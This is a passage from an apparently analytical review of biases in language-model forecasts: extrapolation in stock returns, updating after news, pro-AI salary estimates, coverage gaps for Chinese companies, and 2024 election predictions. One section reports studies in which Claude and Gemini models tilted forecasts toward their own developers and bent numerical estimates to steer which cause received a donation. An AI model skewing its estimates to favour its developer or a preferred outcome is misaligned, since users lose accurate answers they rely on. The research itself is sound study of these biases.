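| Outcomes between low and high | 69% | 78% |

The actual returns averaged 1.1%. GPT-4o's forecasts were clearly higher than the past averages in its prompt, but they may have exceeded the actual returns by chance (p = 0.11). Monthly returns on single stocks have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the average of 500 returns has a standard error of half a point. The first version of the paper (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 stock-months. Its forecasts averaged 2.2% against actual returns of 1.15%, and the difference was significant.

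The range from low to high should contain 80% of outcomes, but GPT-4o's contained 69%. Nearly all of the shortfall is at the top: 19% of returns exceeded the high figure, and 11% fell below the low one. A stock can't lose more than 100% but can gain far more, so very large gains are more common than equally large losses. GPT-4o's range was almost symmetrical around zero and didn't extend far enough upward. The shortfall was smaller in the 2024 version of the paper, where 77% of outcomes fell inside the model's range and 79% fell inside the range of past returns. The two versions used different samples and perhaps different releases of GPT-4o.

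GPT-4o's expected return was 0.6 points too high, its low figure was about right and its high figure was almost 4 points too low. This doesn't look like a constant amount of optimism added to a sound estimate, which would have raised all three figures. The model also overestimated most where the past average was lowest, as if it were pulling every stock towards a usual figure of about 2%. Fewer than 1% of its expected returns were negative. When Chen and colleagues asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, the answers averaged 4.1%. A stock that earned this every month would be worth about 126 times its starting price after ten years, so the model probably hadn't worked out what its answer implied.

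### The same history as prices and as returns

Chen and colleagues then showed GPT-4o a chart of each stock's last twelve months, either as a line of prices or as bars of monthly returns. Its forecasts were 1.76 points higher with the bars than with the line. They were above the stock's past average with the bars and below it with the line. Asking for next month's price instead of next month's return made little difference. In the human experiment they copied, return charts had made people less optimistic than price charts had.

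The paper does not establish why GPT-4o is more pessimistic when shown prices instead of returns. One possibility is that the model forecasts something close to the middle of the values in the chart. Suppose a stock gains 1.4% every month and rises from 100 to 118 over the year. The middle of the return chart is 1.4%, so the model forecasts a gain. The average on the price chart is about 109, and a forecast that moves a tenth of the way from 118 back towards 109 implies a loss of 0.8%. Falling stocks would test this explanation, because their average price is above the current one and the price chart should therefore produce the more optimistic forecast.

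Whatever the cause, the chart's effect is almost three times as large as the 0.6 points of optimism in the main test, and it turns that optimism into pessimism. The 0.6-point figure therefore applies to GPT-4o's forecasts from a table of monthly returns and can't be generalized to other ways of asking. Extrapolation was more consistent across formats. When the model ranked contest stocks from price charts, β₁ fell to 6.3 but remained positive and the largest of the twelve coefficients.

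### Changes in forecasts after news

Yuan and colleagues built a test called EvolveCast from 203 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, each with at least 100 human forecasts. They took a new comment under a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for articles from the week before and kept the one most similar to the comment. This produced 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item. A model answered each question as of the day the question opened. In a separate prompt that included the headline, it answered again as of the day of the news. They compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in Metaculus's community forecast between those two days.

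The six models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Three were reasoning models from DeepSeek's R1 series, and the other three were ordinary models built on the same foundations. Their forecasts moved in the same direction as the community's (up, down or unchanged) in only 22% to 35% of pairs. The change in a model's forecast typically differed from the change in the community's by 15 or 16 points, and the models' forecasts were further from the community's after the news than before it. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models update too cautiously, and suggest that what they learned in training outweighs a short piece of new text.

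A typical miss of 15 points does not show caution, because a model that moves 15 points too far gets the same score as one that moves 15 points too little. As Jhang (2026) points out in *Hearsay or Fact?*, the paper never compares the average size of the models' movements with the humans'. Several features of the design also make the comparison harder to read:

- The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so the smallest possible change was about 10 points. The scoring counted any movement in the community forecast, however small. A model that would have gone from 52% to 55% had to repeat its answer, and was marked wrong if the community had risen by 3 points.
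- A formula converted the human forecasts but not the models'. It leaves 50% at 0.50 but turns 100% into 0.73. If the crowd and a model both went from 50% to 100%, the model would appear to have moved twice as far.
- The community had seen all the news since the question opened, whereas the model saw one headline, so it had less reason to move.

Yuan and colleagues addressed the last of these by supplying all the headlines in order. Agreement on direction fell from 35% to 32% for one of the larger reasoning models and from 34% to 30% for the other. Both more often reported movement when the community had not moved, which does not suggest caution. The best evidence for caution comes from a version without probabilities, in which a model only had to choose whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged. The two larger reasoning models chose "unchanged" too often.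 Even so, agreement for the largest rose to 49%, so the headlines contained useful information that the model failed to turn into a number.

Other experiments don't support a general rule that models under-react. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested models of similar size on 500 questions, 15% of which resolved yes. With news, Qwen2.5-7B's average forecast rose from 33% to 49%, and its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. A second model's average forecast rose from 42% to 48%. News moved these forecasts a long way, mostly in the wrong direction. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) also reports that recent news made some forecasts worse, partly because models gave rumours too much weight.

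Jhang used simpler material, in which a single sentence makes a statement about an everyday scene more or less likely. He tested fifteen set-ups, using models from small open ones to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In all of them, the model's estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. In thirteen, they moved less when the prompt attributed the sentence to an unnamed "someone", which is a sensible way to treat hearsay. People had labelled only whether each sentence made the statement more or less likely, not by how much, so the test can't show whether 16 points is too little or 29 too much.

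Researchers can look for over- and under-reaction without a human standard. A forecaster who already knows they will raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today, so a rational forecaster's changes should be unpredictable from earlier forecasts. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies this idea to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, a prediction market, by regressing each change on the earlier forecast. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise further, a sign of clinging to the initial view. A negative slope suggests over-reaction, but random error can also produce one, because an estimate that is too high by chance will usually be lower the next time. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found over-reaction in models that chose a series of laboratory experiments.

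*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that, in repeated games, the internal estimates of Llama 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little in later ones. Hedging could also look like under-reaction. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that models given news and market prices in the prompt forecast probabilities well below 100% when market prices implied near certainty. Those models may have processed the news correctly but avoided extreme probabilities.

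### Making both mistakes in one forecast

A small example shows how over-extrapolation and under-reaction can occur together. Suppose a company's sales usually grow by 4% a quarter but grew by 10% last quarter, and a fifth of any departure from the usual rate carries over to the next quarter. The correct forecast is then 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2%. A forecaster who assumes three fifths carries over predicts 7.6%.

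The company then announces that it is closing a factory, which will take 4 points off growth. The correct forecast falls to 1.2%. The forecaster under-reacts, subtracting only half of the 4 points, and predicts 5.6%. The error is 4.4 points, of which 2.4 come from extrapolating the series and 2 from under-reacting to the news.

If the company had instead announced a large order worth 4 extra points, the correct forecast would have been 9.2% and the forecaster would have said 9.6%. The two mistakes would almost have cancelled out. A researcher who checked only forecasts made after good news could conclude that this forecaster was nearly perfect. To measure each mistake, the researcher has to vary the past figures and the news separately.

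### Three meanings of recency

People describe all of these results as being about recency, but the word covers at least three different things.

The regressions on past returns directly measure how much weight a model gives to the latest items in its prompt, because the coefficients compare the latest week or month with earlier ones. EvolveCast measures this only indirectly, by comparing a single headline with the full sequence. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models gave too much weight to the earlier headlines.

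A model's forecasts may also depend on how much weight it gives to the latest period in its training text. A model whose text ends during a long boom might treat booms as normal. None of these experiments measures that weight. Chen and colleagues removed names and dates from the returns, which makes it hard for the model to connect them with any period it has read about. Measuring the weight would require models with different training cutoffs. It is also a separate question which year a model assumes is the present.

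The last is persistence of the status quo, the expectation that things will stay as they are. EvolveCast comes closest to measuring this, since a model that expects no change will revise its forecast little after news. A coarse scale or treating the headline as unreliable could also produce small revisions. The two prompts were separate, so the model could not have been repeating a number it had already given.

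A status quo forecast also depends on which quantity the forecaster expects to stay the same. If a stock has just risen by 10%, expecting the same price means predicting a return of zero, while expecting the same return means predicting another 10% rise, which is extreme extrapolation.

### Trying to remove extrapolation

Chen and colleagues tried four additions to the S&P 500 prompt, where the coefficient on the latest month had been 9.2. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step barely changed it, to 9.1, and telling it to avoid human biases raised it to 9.7. Asking it to choose a suitable model for the data lowered it to 7.6. The most effective addition summarised research showing that investors extrapolate and asked whether the recent pattern was likely to reverse, which lowered the coefficient to 6.2. GPT-4o can list and define extrapolation bias when asked, so the problem isn't ignorance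 of the bias.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, compared prompts with further training. They showed Qwen3-32B twelve past returns for an S&P 500 company, without names or dates, and asked for the next month's return. Repeating this across companies from 2016 to 2024 produced 51,724 forecasts. They then trained the model on returns from 2001 to 2011, using the return that followed as the correct answer. This training method leaves the original weights unchanged and adds new ones, usually less than 1% of the total.

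| | Weight on latest month's return | Average forecast or return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.394 | 1.1% |
| Told it is a rational investor | 0.430 | not reported |
| Warned about extrapolation | 0.234 | not reported |
| After fine-tuning | −0.120 | 2.9% |
| Actual returns | −0.048 | 1.1% |

Unlike the Forcerank rankings, these forecasts are numbers, so they show how strong the extrapolation is. When last month's return was 10 points higher, the original model's forecast rose by 3.9 points, but the correct change was a drop of about half a point. After fine-tuning, the model no longer extrapolated, but it predicted a reversal two and a half times as strong as the real one. Its forecasts became positively related to actual returns, though they explained only about 0.1% of the variation.

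The last column shows that extrapolation and optimism are different errors. The original model extrapolated strongly, but its average forecast was right. Fine-tuning removed the extrapolation but made the average forecast 1.8 points too high. Gao and colleagues present the training as a correction and don't discuss this side effect.

They also tested the model on artificial series. It forecast each value twice, first two rounds ahead and then one round ahead. They regressed the error of the later forecast on the revision between the two. A negative slope means revisions go too far. The slope was −0.46 for series in which each value was independent of the last, and −0.26 for random walks, in which each value equals the last plus a random step. After fine-tuning, no slope was significantly different from zero.

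These two results are less clear evidence of extrapolation than the stock forecasts. A forecaster who always repeated the latest value would have a slope of −0.5 on the independent series, so this habit could explain almost all of the first result. The same forecaster would have a slope of zero on random walks, so something else must explain the second. Random error is one possible explanation, because an error that makes the later forecast too high also makes the revision too large and leaves the outcome below the forecast.

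The prompt affected how much the models extrapolated, though no prompt Gao and colleagues tried eliminated the tendency. A specific warning removed about two fifths of the extrapolation in Qwen3-32B, and the research summary removed about a third in GPT-4o. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that extrapolation is a property of the model's weights and not of how the question is asked.

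The success of fine-tuning is weak evidence about where the tendency came from, because training can replace a habit whatever its origin, and could presumably also teach a model to extrapolate if it didn't already. Gao and colleagues suspect financial journalism in the training text, perhaps reinforced by the people who rated answers during post-training. But GPT-4o treated the figures the same way when they were presented as cash flows instead of stock returns, which suggests a more general habit with lists of numbers. Giving the same lists to matched checkpoints from before and after post-training would show whether the habit was there before post-training. Testing the fine-tuned model on price charts or cash flows would also help, because Gao and colleagues tested it only on the kind of prompt it was trained on.

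## Estimates about AI jobs and foreign companies

Chen, Green and colleagues removed company names from their stock data so that GPT-4o could use only the numbers. Other researchers have left the names in to test whether a forecast depends on its subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, report that models overestimate salaries and degree counts more for AI jobs and programmes than for similar ones. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, found that an American model was more optimistic about Chinese companies than a Chinese model was. The two biases probably have different causes, and the second is much better understood.

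### Advice and salaries

Trabelsi and colleagues tested eleven models, none of which could search the web. They first used 100 prompts to ask for ranked lists of five recommendations about investments, study, careers and startups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about study or startups, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments. Nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists, so Trabelsi and colleagues treat these figures as a measure of prominence, not bias. The prompts also asked for the best or most promising options at the moment, which encourages fashionable answers.

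The salary experiment compares the models' estimates with salaries in applications that American employers filed between 2023 and 2025 to hire skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas. Trabelsi and colleagues matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs that had the same year, state, occupation code, industry code and wage level, an official grade of skill and experience. They gave the models each job's title, occupation, city, industry, year and number of positions, and asked for its annual salary. The estimates were on average 11.0% too high for the AI jobs and 3.5% too high for the others, a difference of 7.5 percentage points.

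"Too high" means above the prevailing wage, which is the usual pay for an occupation in an area at a given level. But the model was asked for the salary, and employers must pay at least the prevailing wage and may pay more. If they pay AI specialists further above the prevailing wage than other people with the same occupation code, a perfectly accurate model would seem biased towards AI. Researchers could check this because the applications also include the pay each employer offered.

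### Changing only the job title

The follow-up gives stronger evidence that the AI label itself matters. Trabelsi and colleagues took 495 pairs, each with an AI job and a matched job, and asked models to estimate the pay for every job under both titles. For example, a model might estimate the pay for the same position in Texas once as "machine learning engineer" and once as "software developer". The AI title raised the estimate by 10.2% on average, with a 95% interval from 9.0% to 11.4%. The jobs in the matched comparison could still differ in other ways, such as the city, but in the follow-up only the title changed, so the title must have caused the increase.

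The increase may still be reasonable, because a job title carries information about pay, just as a founder's experience carries information about a startup's chances. In these pairs, the prevailing wage was 2.7% higher for the AI jobs. If a model would put a job at $120,000 under the ordinary title, the AI title adds about $12,200, while the difference in the records would justify only about $3,200. Trabelsi and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate a real premium. But the prevailing wage depends mainly on occupation, area and level, and the paired jobs were already matched on occupation, state and level. The records would therefore show little premium even if AI specialists earn much more.

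The experiment also swapped whole job titles, because too few pairs differed only by the term "AI". Some of the 10% may therefore come from other words in the titles, such as "senior", especially as the models did not see the wage level. Adding the wage level to the prompt would remove much of this problem. Swapping in other fashionable titles, such as "blockchain engineer", would show whether the effect is specific to AI.

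### Degrees in AI and in other computing subjects

The last experiment avoids the problem with wages because its outcome is a simple count. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a programme at an American college awarded in a year. Trabelsi and colleagues matched 304 annual records of AI programmes with 304 from fifteen nearby fields, including computer science and cybersecurity. They matched on year, type of award, region, the college's size and type, and roughly how many credentials the programme had awarded the year before. The models were given the previous year's number if there was one. The error on each record was

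error = ln((1 + predicted number) / (1 + actual number))

On this measure, the models overestimated AI programmes by 28% more than the others, with an interval from 13% to 46%.

This doesn't mean that they predicted 28% too many AI graduates, because adding 1 to each count gives small errors a large effect when the actual number is low. The 1 avoids dividing by zero, since the actual number was zero in 209 of the 608 records. Predicting one graduate when there were none doubles the ratio, while predicting 101 when there were 100 raises it by only 1%. Much of the result could therefore come from predicting a few graduates for new programmes that had none. Among records with a figure for the previous year, the difference fell to 15%, and the interval only just excluded zero. The difference also varied by year, at 18% in 2022, 8% in 2023 and 54% in 2024, and only the 2024 figure was statistically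 significant.

| Model | Advice lists that include AI | Extra overestimate for AI salaries (points) | Extra overestimate for AI degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71% | 18.9 | 26% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 73% | 8.8 | 74% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65% | 8.1 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 8.0 | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85% | 7.4 | 12% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81% | 5.9 | 10% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86% | 5.8 | 22% |
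| Qwen3.6-27B | 81% | 5.6 | 7% |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 57% | 5.0 | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 4.6 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 4.6 | 13% |

All eleven models leaned towards AI in both experiments, although five of the degree figures could be due to chance. If a single tendency to favour AI explained both results, models with larger salary effects would tend to have larger degree effects, but the rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.2. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, is near the bottom on salaries and third on degrees. Eleven models are too few to measure that correlation well, but the table gives little reason to think that each model has one general level of favour towards AI.

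### An American and a Chinese model on Chinese companies

Cao and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 on 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Both models' training text ended in mid-2024. The researchers gave each model a company's name and ticker symbol and asked it to forecast the company's share price and earnings per share for the end of 2024, and to write a short description of the business.

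GPT-4.1's price forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek R1's. The reported figures imply averages of about 22.0 yuan for GPT-4.1 and 19.6 for DeepSeek R1, against an actual average of 19.3. GPT-4.1's earnings forecasts were also higher, by 0.40 yuan per share, when actual earnings averaged only about 0.6. Its descriptions were more positive, and its forecasts were less accurate, with average errors 12% larger for prices and 68% larger for earnings.

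Neither model forecast prices well. In a discussion also titled *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Zhang (2026) calculates that even DeepSeek R1's price forecasts missed by 8.8 yuan on average, or more than 40% of the average forecast. One reason may be that the prompt didn't include the current share price, so each model had to recall or guess it. GPT-4.1 may have recalled older, higher prices without forecasting larger gains. Cao and colleagues also asked the models whether each price would rise, which could help to test this explanation, but they analyse only the prices, earnings and descriptions.

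The researchers attribute the gap to news missing from the model's training data. Over two years, the average company appeared in 27 articles in their Chinese news database and 1.7 in their American one. The Chinese articles were more often negative than positive, so a model trained on few of them would have missed more bad news than good.

If this explanation is right, the gap should depend on which news is missing, and it did. GPT-4.1's price forecasts were about 3 yuan above DeepSeek R1's for companies whose negative news appeared only in Chinese outlets, and about 0.7 yuan below for companies whose positive news appeared only there. A general bias in favor of Chinese companies would not produce this reversal. Chinese companies that are also listed on American exchanges get more coverage in English, and for them the gap was about 30% smaller for prices and 55% smaller for earnings. For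 5,844 American companies, the two models' forecasts did not differ significantly.

Cao and colleagues also invented 100 companies with Chinese-sounding names and again found no significant difference. Zhang asks what the models could have based these forecasts on, and where the invented companies' financial data used in the analysis came from. The result is still useful because it suggests that a Chinese name alone doesn't make GPT-4.1 more optimistic than DeepSeek R1.

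### Adding the missing news

In the most direct test, both models' prompts also included summaries of all the Chinese articles about a company from the previous two years. GPT-4.1's price forecasts fell by 3.2 yuan on average, and the gap between the models was no longer statistically significant for prices or earnings. The results for tone are harder to interpret, because one table shows a remaining gap near zero and another implies a large gap in the opposite direction.

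DeepSeek R1's average price forecast rose by only 0.002 yuan, with a standard error of 0.002. An error that small across almost 5,000 companies suggests that a typical forecast changed by less than 0.2 yuan. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the news already being in DeepSeek R1's training data. Even so, it is surprising that so much added text barely changed the forecasts, so the experiment is worth repeating.

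They also conclude that the news was absent from GPT-4.1's training text, because a model that had been trained on it but learned it poorly would have corrected its forecasts only partly. This goes further than the evidence, since a clear summary in the prompt could completely outweigh weak knowledge from training. The test supports only the conclusion that GPT-4.1 lacked usable knowledge of the news, whether or not the news was in its training text.

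Other changes to the prompt had smaller effects. Letting both models search the web reduced the price gap by 78%, and asking in Mandarin reduced it by about a third. The main weakness, as Zhang points out, is that the study compares only one developer from each country. Cao and colleagues still found a gap of 1.7 yuan when they replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, but that is also an OpenAI model.

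### Three explanations for a tilt towards a subject

Cao and colleagues propose that a model may give high estimates for a subject because its training text lacks some of the facts. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with failed companies, which get less press than large companies that survive. Failed AI projects may also get little attention.

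The training text may instead contain the facts alongside a lot of enthusiastic writing about AI. A model that has read thousands of articles about huge AI salaries may associate "AI" with high pay even if it has also read accurate wage tables. The third possibility is that the model acquired a preference in post-training, when developers train it to describe itself as an AI assistant and human raters may reward answers that sound ambitious. In the sum of influences set out earlier, the first two explanations belong to the tilt from the training text and the third to the tilt from post-training.

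| | Missing coverage | Enthusiastic coverage | Preference from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text added to the prompt | The missing facts remove the tilt, but facts the model already knows do not | Reliable figures reduce the tilt, but more enthusiastic articles do not | The tilt remains when the added evidence is balanced |
| Base model | Already has the tilt | Already has the tilt | Has little or no tilt |
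| Models from different countries | Differ where their training text covers different facts | Agree where they have read similar text | Differ between developers, unless these train for the same preference |

These predictions are less distinct in practice. Suppose the correct salary is 100, a model would estimate 110 from its training alone, and the prompt includes figures that point to 100. If the model gives the prompt four times as much weight as its training, it answers 102. The overestimate shrinks from 10 to 2 whether it came from missing facts or from enthusiastic articles. A preference that added 10% to the final answer would still raise it from 100 to 110, but if the preference changed only the estimate from training, its effect would shrink too.

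Cao and colleagues could have separated these cases better with a control in which GPT-4.1 read an equal amount of news that American outlets had already covered. If missing coverage is the cause, that news should change little. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) instead tests models with balanced or unbalanced arguments about hypothetical investments. If a model still leans one way when the arguments are balanced, the lean comes from its training, though it could come from either stage.

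In the degree experiment, the tilt towards AI was about half as large among programmes with a figure for the previous year, a hint that adding facts reduces the tilt. But programmes without that figure are mostly new or irregular, so they may differ in other ways. A cleaner test would give the models the same records with and without the figure.

Comparing base models would separate post-training from the other two explanations, but neither study did this. The comparison is possible for open-weight families that publish their base models. The title swap would suit it well because a base model could continue a form listing a job's details and salary, which requires much less instruction-following than the OptimismBench prompts did.

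The comparison between countries is less informative about AI jobs than about Chinese companies. American, Chinese and French models all leaned towards AI. They could have done so because they were all trained on enthusiastic coverage, or because developers everywhere instil this preference when they train AI assistants. A developer's country is also only a rough guide to what its models have learned. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models, and all twenty answered more like American people than Chinese people.

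Missing coverage best explains the gap for Chinese companies, because the gap reversed when the missing news was good and closed when the models received the missing coverage. All three explanations remain possible for AI jobs and degrees, and part of the salary result may not be a bias.

### Forecasts that affect the model's own developer

The evidence that a model's preferences can affect its forecasts is better when its own developer is involved. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for the chance that the AI bubble would burst within five years. The user mentioned thinking of investing in an AI company, and the researchers varied the company. The chance of a general crash should not depend on which company the user names, but Claude models gave a lower probability when it was Anthropic, their developer. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such effect for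 OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly higher probability when the company was Google.

A model might have misread this question as being about the company's own prospects, so Betley and colleagues also showed models a tweet arguing that language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). They asked how likely it was that any company would reach it using language models, and varied only which company the tweet tagged. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 gave higher probabilities when the tweet tagged Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave lower ones when it tagged Google.

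Missing facts are an unlikely cause, because the event is the same whichever company the prompt names. Enthusiastic articles about Anthropic could explain the Claude results, but they should affect other developers' models too. The neutral GPT result is only weak evidence against this explanation, because it compares OpenAI with the average of five other companies, where a general bias toward Anthropic would hardly show up. The effects were often small, and Betley and colleagues designed most of their tests using Claude models first, so the results are not a fair ranking of developers.

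A third experiment shows a much larger effect on numerical estimates. Betley and colleagues asked for quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate above a certain threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and any other estimate to a donation to a bad one. Half the prompts swapped the two causes. The threshold was the model's own median answer without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would give an answer that favored the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored it about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. The bet contains no information about the quantities, so the models must have responded to the consequences of their answers, perhaps partly because they assumed the user would want the good cause to win.

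These experiments show that preferences can change an estimate, but they don't show when the models acquired those preferences. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that a model can favour the developer of whatever identity the prompt assigns it. When told that they were a fictional model called Kingo, models associated its fictional developer, Ramp AI, with good words. News coverage can't explain this, because there is none of Ramp AI. The test measured word associations rather than forecasts, but the same method would work for the bubble question. If Claude became more optimistic about OpenAI after being told that OpenAI had built it, its lean would depend on the identity it was given rather than on a fixed opinion of Anthropic.

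## Predicted voters in the 2024 US election

Betley and colleagues found that a model's preferences can shift its estimates, and people often suspect such shifts in politics. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, several models predicted that a clear majority of voters liked Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, while polls showed opinion about evenly divided. These predictions do not establish that the models preferred her to the Republican, Donald Trump. A model may favour one candidate, predict that voters like another and expect a third to win, and there is only weak evidence that its predictions about voters reveal its own preference.

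### Twelve models and 12,606 prompts

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned twelve models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the candidates, the issues, election procedures and the likely result. They asked each one in 22 ways, some of which added an instruction or a statement about the user, such as "I am a Republican". Eight of the models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had no internet access, and the other four could search.

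A model without internet access can't learn about debates or new polls, so changes in its answers during the campaign must have another cause. GPT-4o's answers shifted at the start of October, when OpenAI replaced the version behind that name. Several Claude and GPT models also shifted on 3 September, for reasons Cen and colleagues could not identify. Answers varied a little from day to day even with random sampling turned off. Changes in these models' daily forecasts could therefore be mistaken for responses to the campaign.

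Many of the models refused to say who would win, probably because their developers had trained them to avoid election predictions. To get around this, Cen and colleagues wrote 41 questions based on earlier exit polls, which survey people who have just voted. They asked the models to predict what percentage of voters would give each answer. Each question had four versions, one about voters in general and one each about the supporters of Harris, Trump and Joe Biden, who had withdrawn from the race two days before the study began.

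### Working back from answers to votes

Suppose a model predicts that 90% of Harris voters, 10% of Trump voters and 52% of all voters will say that Harris has the right temperament to be president. If everyone votes for one of the two, and h is the share who vote for Harris, then

52 = 90h + 10(1 − h)

so h = 42/80, or 52.5%. The model has implied that Harris will win the popular vote without ever answering that question. In general,

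h = (A − T) / (H − T)

where A, H and T are the predicted percentages for all voters, Harris voters and Trump voters.

The result is only reliable when the two groups differ a lot. In the example, an error of one point in A moves h by 1.25 points. But suppose the question is about military service, and the model predicts that 12% of Harris voters and 16% of Trump voters have served. If it predicts 14% for all voters, Harris's implied share of the vote is 50%. If it predicts 13%, her share is 75%, and rounding alone could cause that difference.

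Cen and colleagues solved for the shares one question at a time, using the answers from every day up to the election. One version of their analysis also included Biden voters. With three groups, a yes-or-no question gives one equation for two unknown shares (the third follows because they sum to 100%), and repeating the question daily adds little when the answers hardly change. Harris and Biden voters are also likely to answer alike, so the split between them means little. The version without Biden voters is easier to interpret.

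In that version, GPT-4o's implied electorate changed with the question. Its forecasts of how much issues mattered to voters generally implied an electorate closer to Harris's supporters, while its forecasts on the candidates, the performance of the federal government and the prospects of the next generation implied one closer to Trump's. An election has only one electorate, so these forecasts are incoherent, much like probabilities of success and failure that don't sum to 100%.

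The changes don't necessarily mean that GPT-4o's expectation of the result depended on the topic, because an error about either group of supporters also changes h. If the model in the first example had put Trump voters at 20% instead of 10% and kept the same prediction for all voters, h would have been 32/70, or 46%, and the implied winner would have been Trump. Such errors are likely, because models tend to stereotype groups. Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024), in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, asked a model to vote as a random member of various groups, such as rural Christians in Pennsylvania. It almost always chose the candidate most of the group would be expected to support.

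Some answers don't match any possible mix of voters. GPT-4o's prediction for the share of all voters who expect life to get better for the next generation was lower than its separate predictions for Harris, Trump and Biden voters. An average can't be lower than every number that goes into it. The method can hide such errors because it accepts the closest fit. If the model in the first example had predicted 5% for all voters, the closest fit would be an electorate made up entirely of Trump voters, which would look like a confident forecast. Cen and colleagues dropped questions for which they found no solution, but they still list the question about the next generation among those pointing to Trump.

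A better estimate would fit one value of h to all 41 questions and give more weight to those on which the groups differ most:

h = Σ(A − T)(H − T) / Σ(H − T)²

Suppose the model answers 12% for all voters on the military service question. That answer alone would imply that everyone votes for Harris. Combining it with the temperament question puts her share at 3,376/6,416, or 52.6%, so the uninformative question barely affects the estimate. Some models will forecast the vote both when asked directly and through indirect questions. Comparing their two forecasts would show whether the method recovers what a model would have said if asked directly.

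### How popular the models expected Harris to be

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses the same dataset more simply. It compares the predicted share of voters with a favourable opinion of each candidate to five polls from July to October 2024, by Ipsos, ABC News with Ipsos, Quinnipiac, Gallup and CNN.

Nine models gave usable answers about Harris, and their averages over the campaign were all too high, by 10 to 40 points. The median was about 60%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were well above 80%. For Trump, the models were typically 5 to 8 points below the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls but above the other three, including 10 to 15 points above the ABC News poll. Their averages were also much closer together for Trump, with only about 10 points between the highest and lowest.

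The Trump results help to explain the Harris results. "Favorable" was the first answer listed, and a model might lean towards it whoever the candidate is. The calculation used for the Manifold markets can separate this tendency from a political bias towards Harris, assuming that the bias raises forecasts for her as much as it lowers forecasts for Trump. The median forecast for Harris was about 12 points too high, and the forecasts for Trump were roughly right on average, so the tendency and the bias each account for roughly 6 points of the typical error for Harris.

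Outdated polls are an unlikely cause. GPT-4o's training text ended in October 2023, and Harris's ratings rose after she became the candidate in the summer of 2024, so estimates based on old polls should have been too low. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models' training text contained much more about Trump than about Harris. Gaps in coverage could matter here, as they did for Chinese companies, if that text included few polls about Harris and the models' estimates were based on other writing about her.

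Internet access did not consistently help, even though current polls were easy to find. This is weak evidence about search, because Cen and colleagues cut answers off after a fixed length, and the searching models often reached that limit before giving an answer. The polls are also an imperfect standard, because the Ipsos, ABC News and Gallup polls covered all adults, whereas the models were predicting the answers of people who vote in November. That difference could explain a gap of a few points, but not one of 30 points.

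### A forecast of 42%

The claim that all nine models overpredicted Harris's popularity is hard to reconcile with the one full answer that Parikh and colleagues quote. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that 42% of voters would have a favourable opinion of her, 51% an unfavourable one and 7% no answer. Parikh and colleagues say the median prediction of 60% was 10 to 15 points above the average poll, so the polls averaged between 45% and 50%. Claude's answer was therefore 3 to 8 points below the polling average.

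Both can be true, because the claim is about averages over the campaign. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts would then have to have been much higher on other days. If the forecast was 42% half the time, for example, it would have needed to be 74% the rest of the time to average 58%. Swings that large would need their own explanation, because the model had no access to news.

The figure for GPT-4o is also hard to reconcile with the mixture analysis. If GPT-4o expected 80% of all voters to like Harris, along with 95% of her own voters and 10% of Trump's, then Harris voters would make up 82% of the implied electorate. Yet Cen and colleagues report that its answers about the candidates pointed to Trump. The two analyses may use different questions, since several of the 41 mention Harris. The dataset is public, so researchers could check the daily figures and whether any predictions about Harris's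 own supporters entered the averages. Until they do, the safest reading is that most of these models overestimated her popularity on average, by an uncertain amount.

### Models that did not answer

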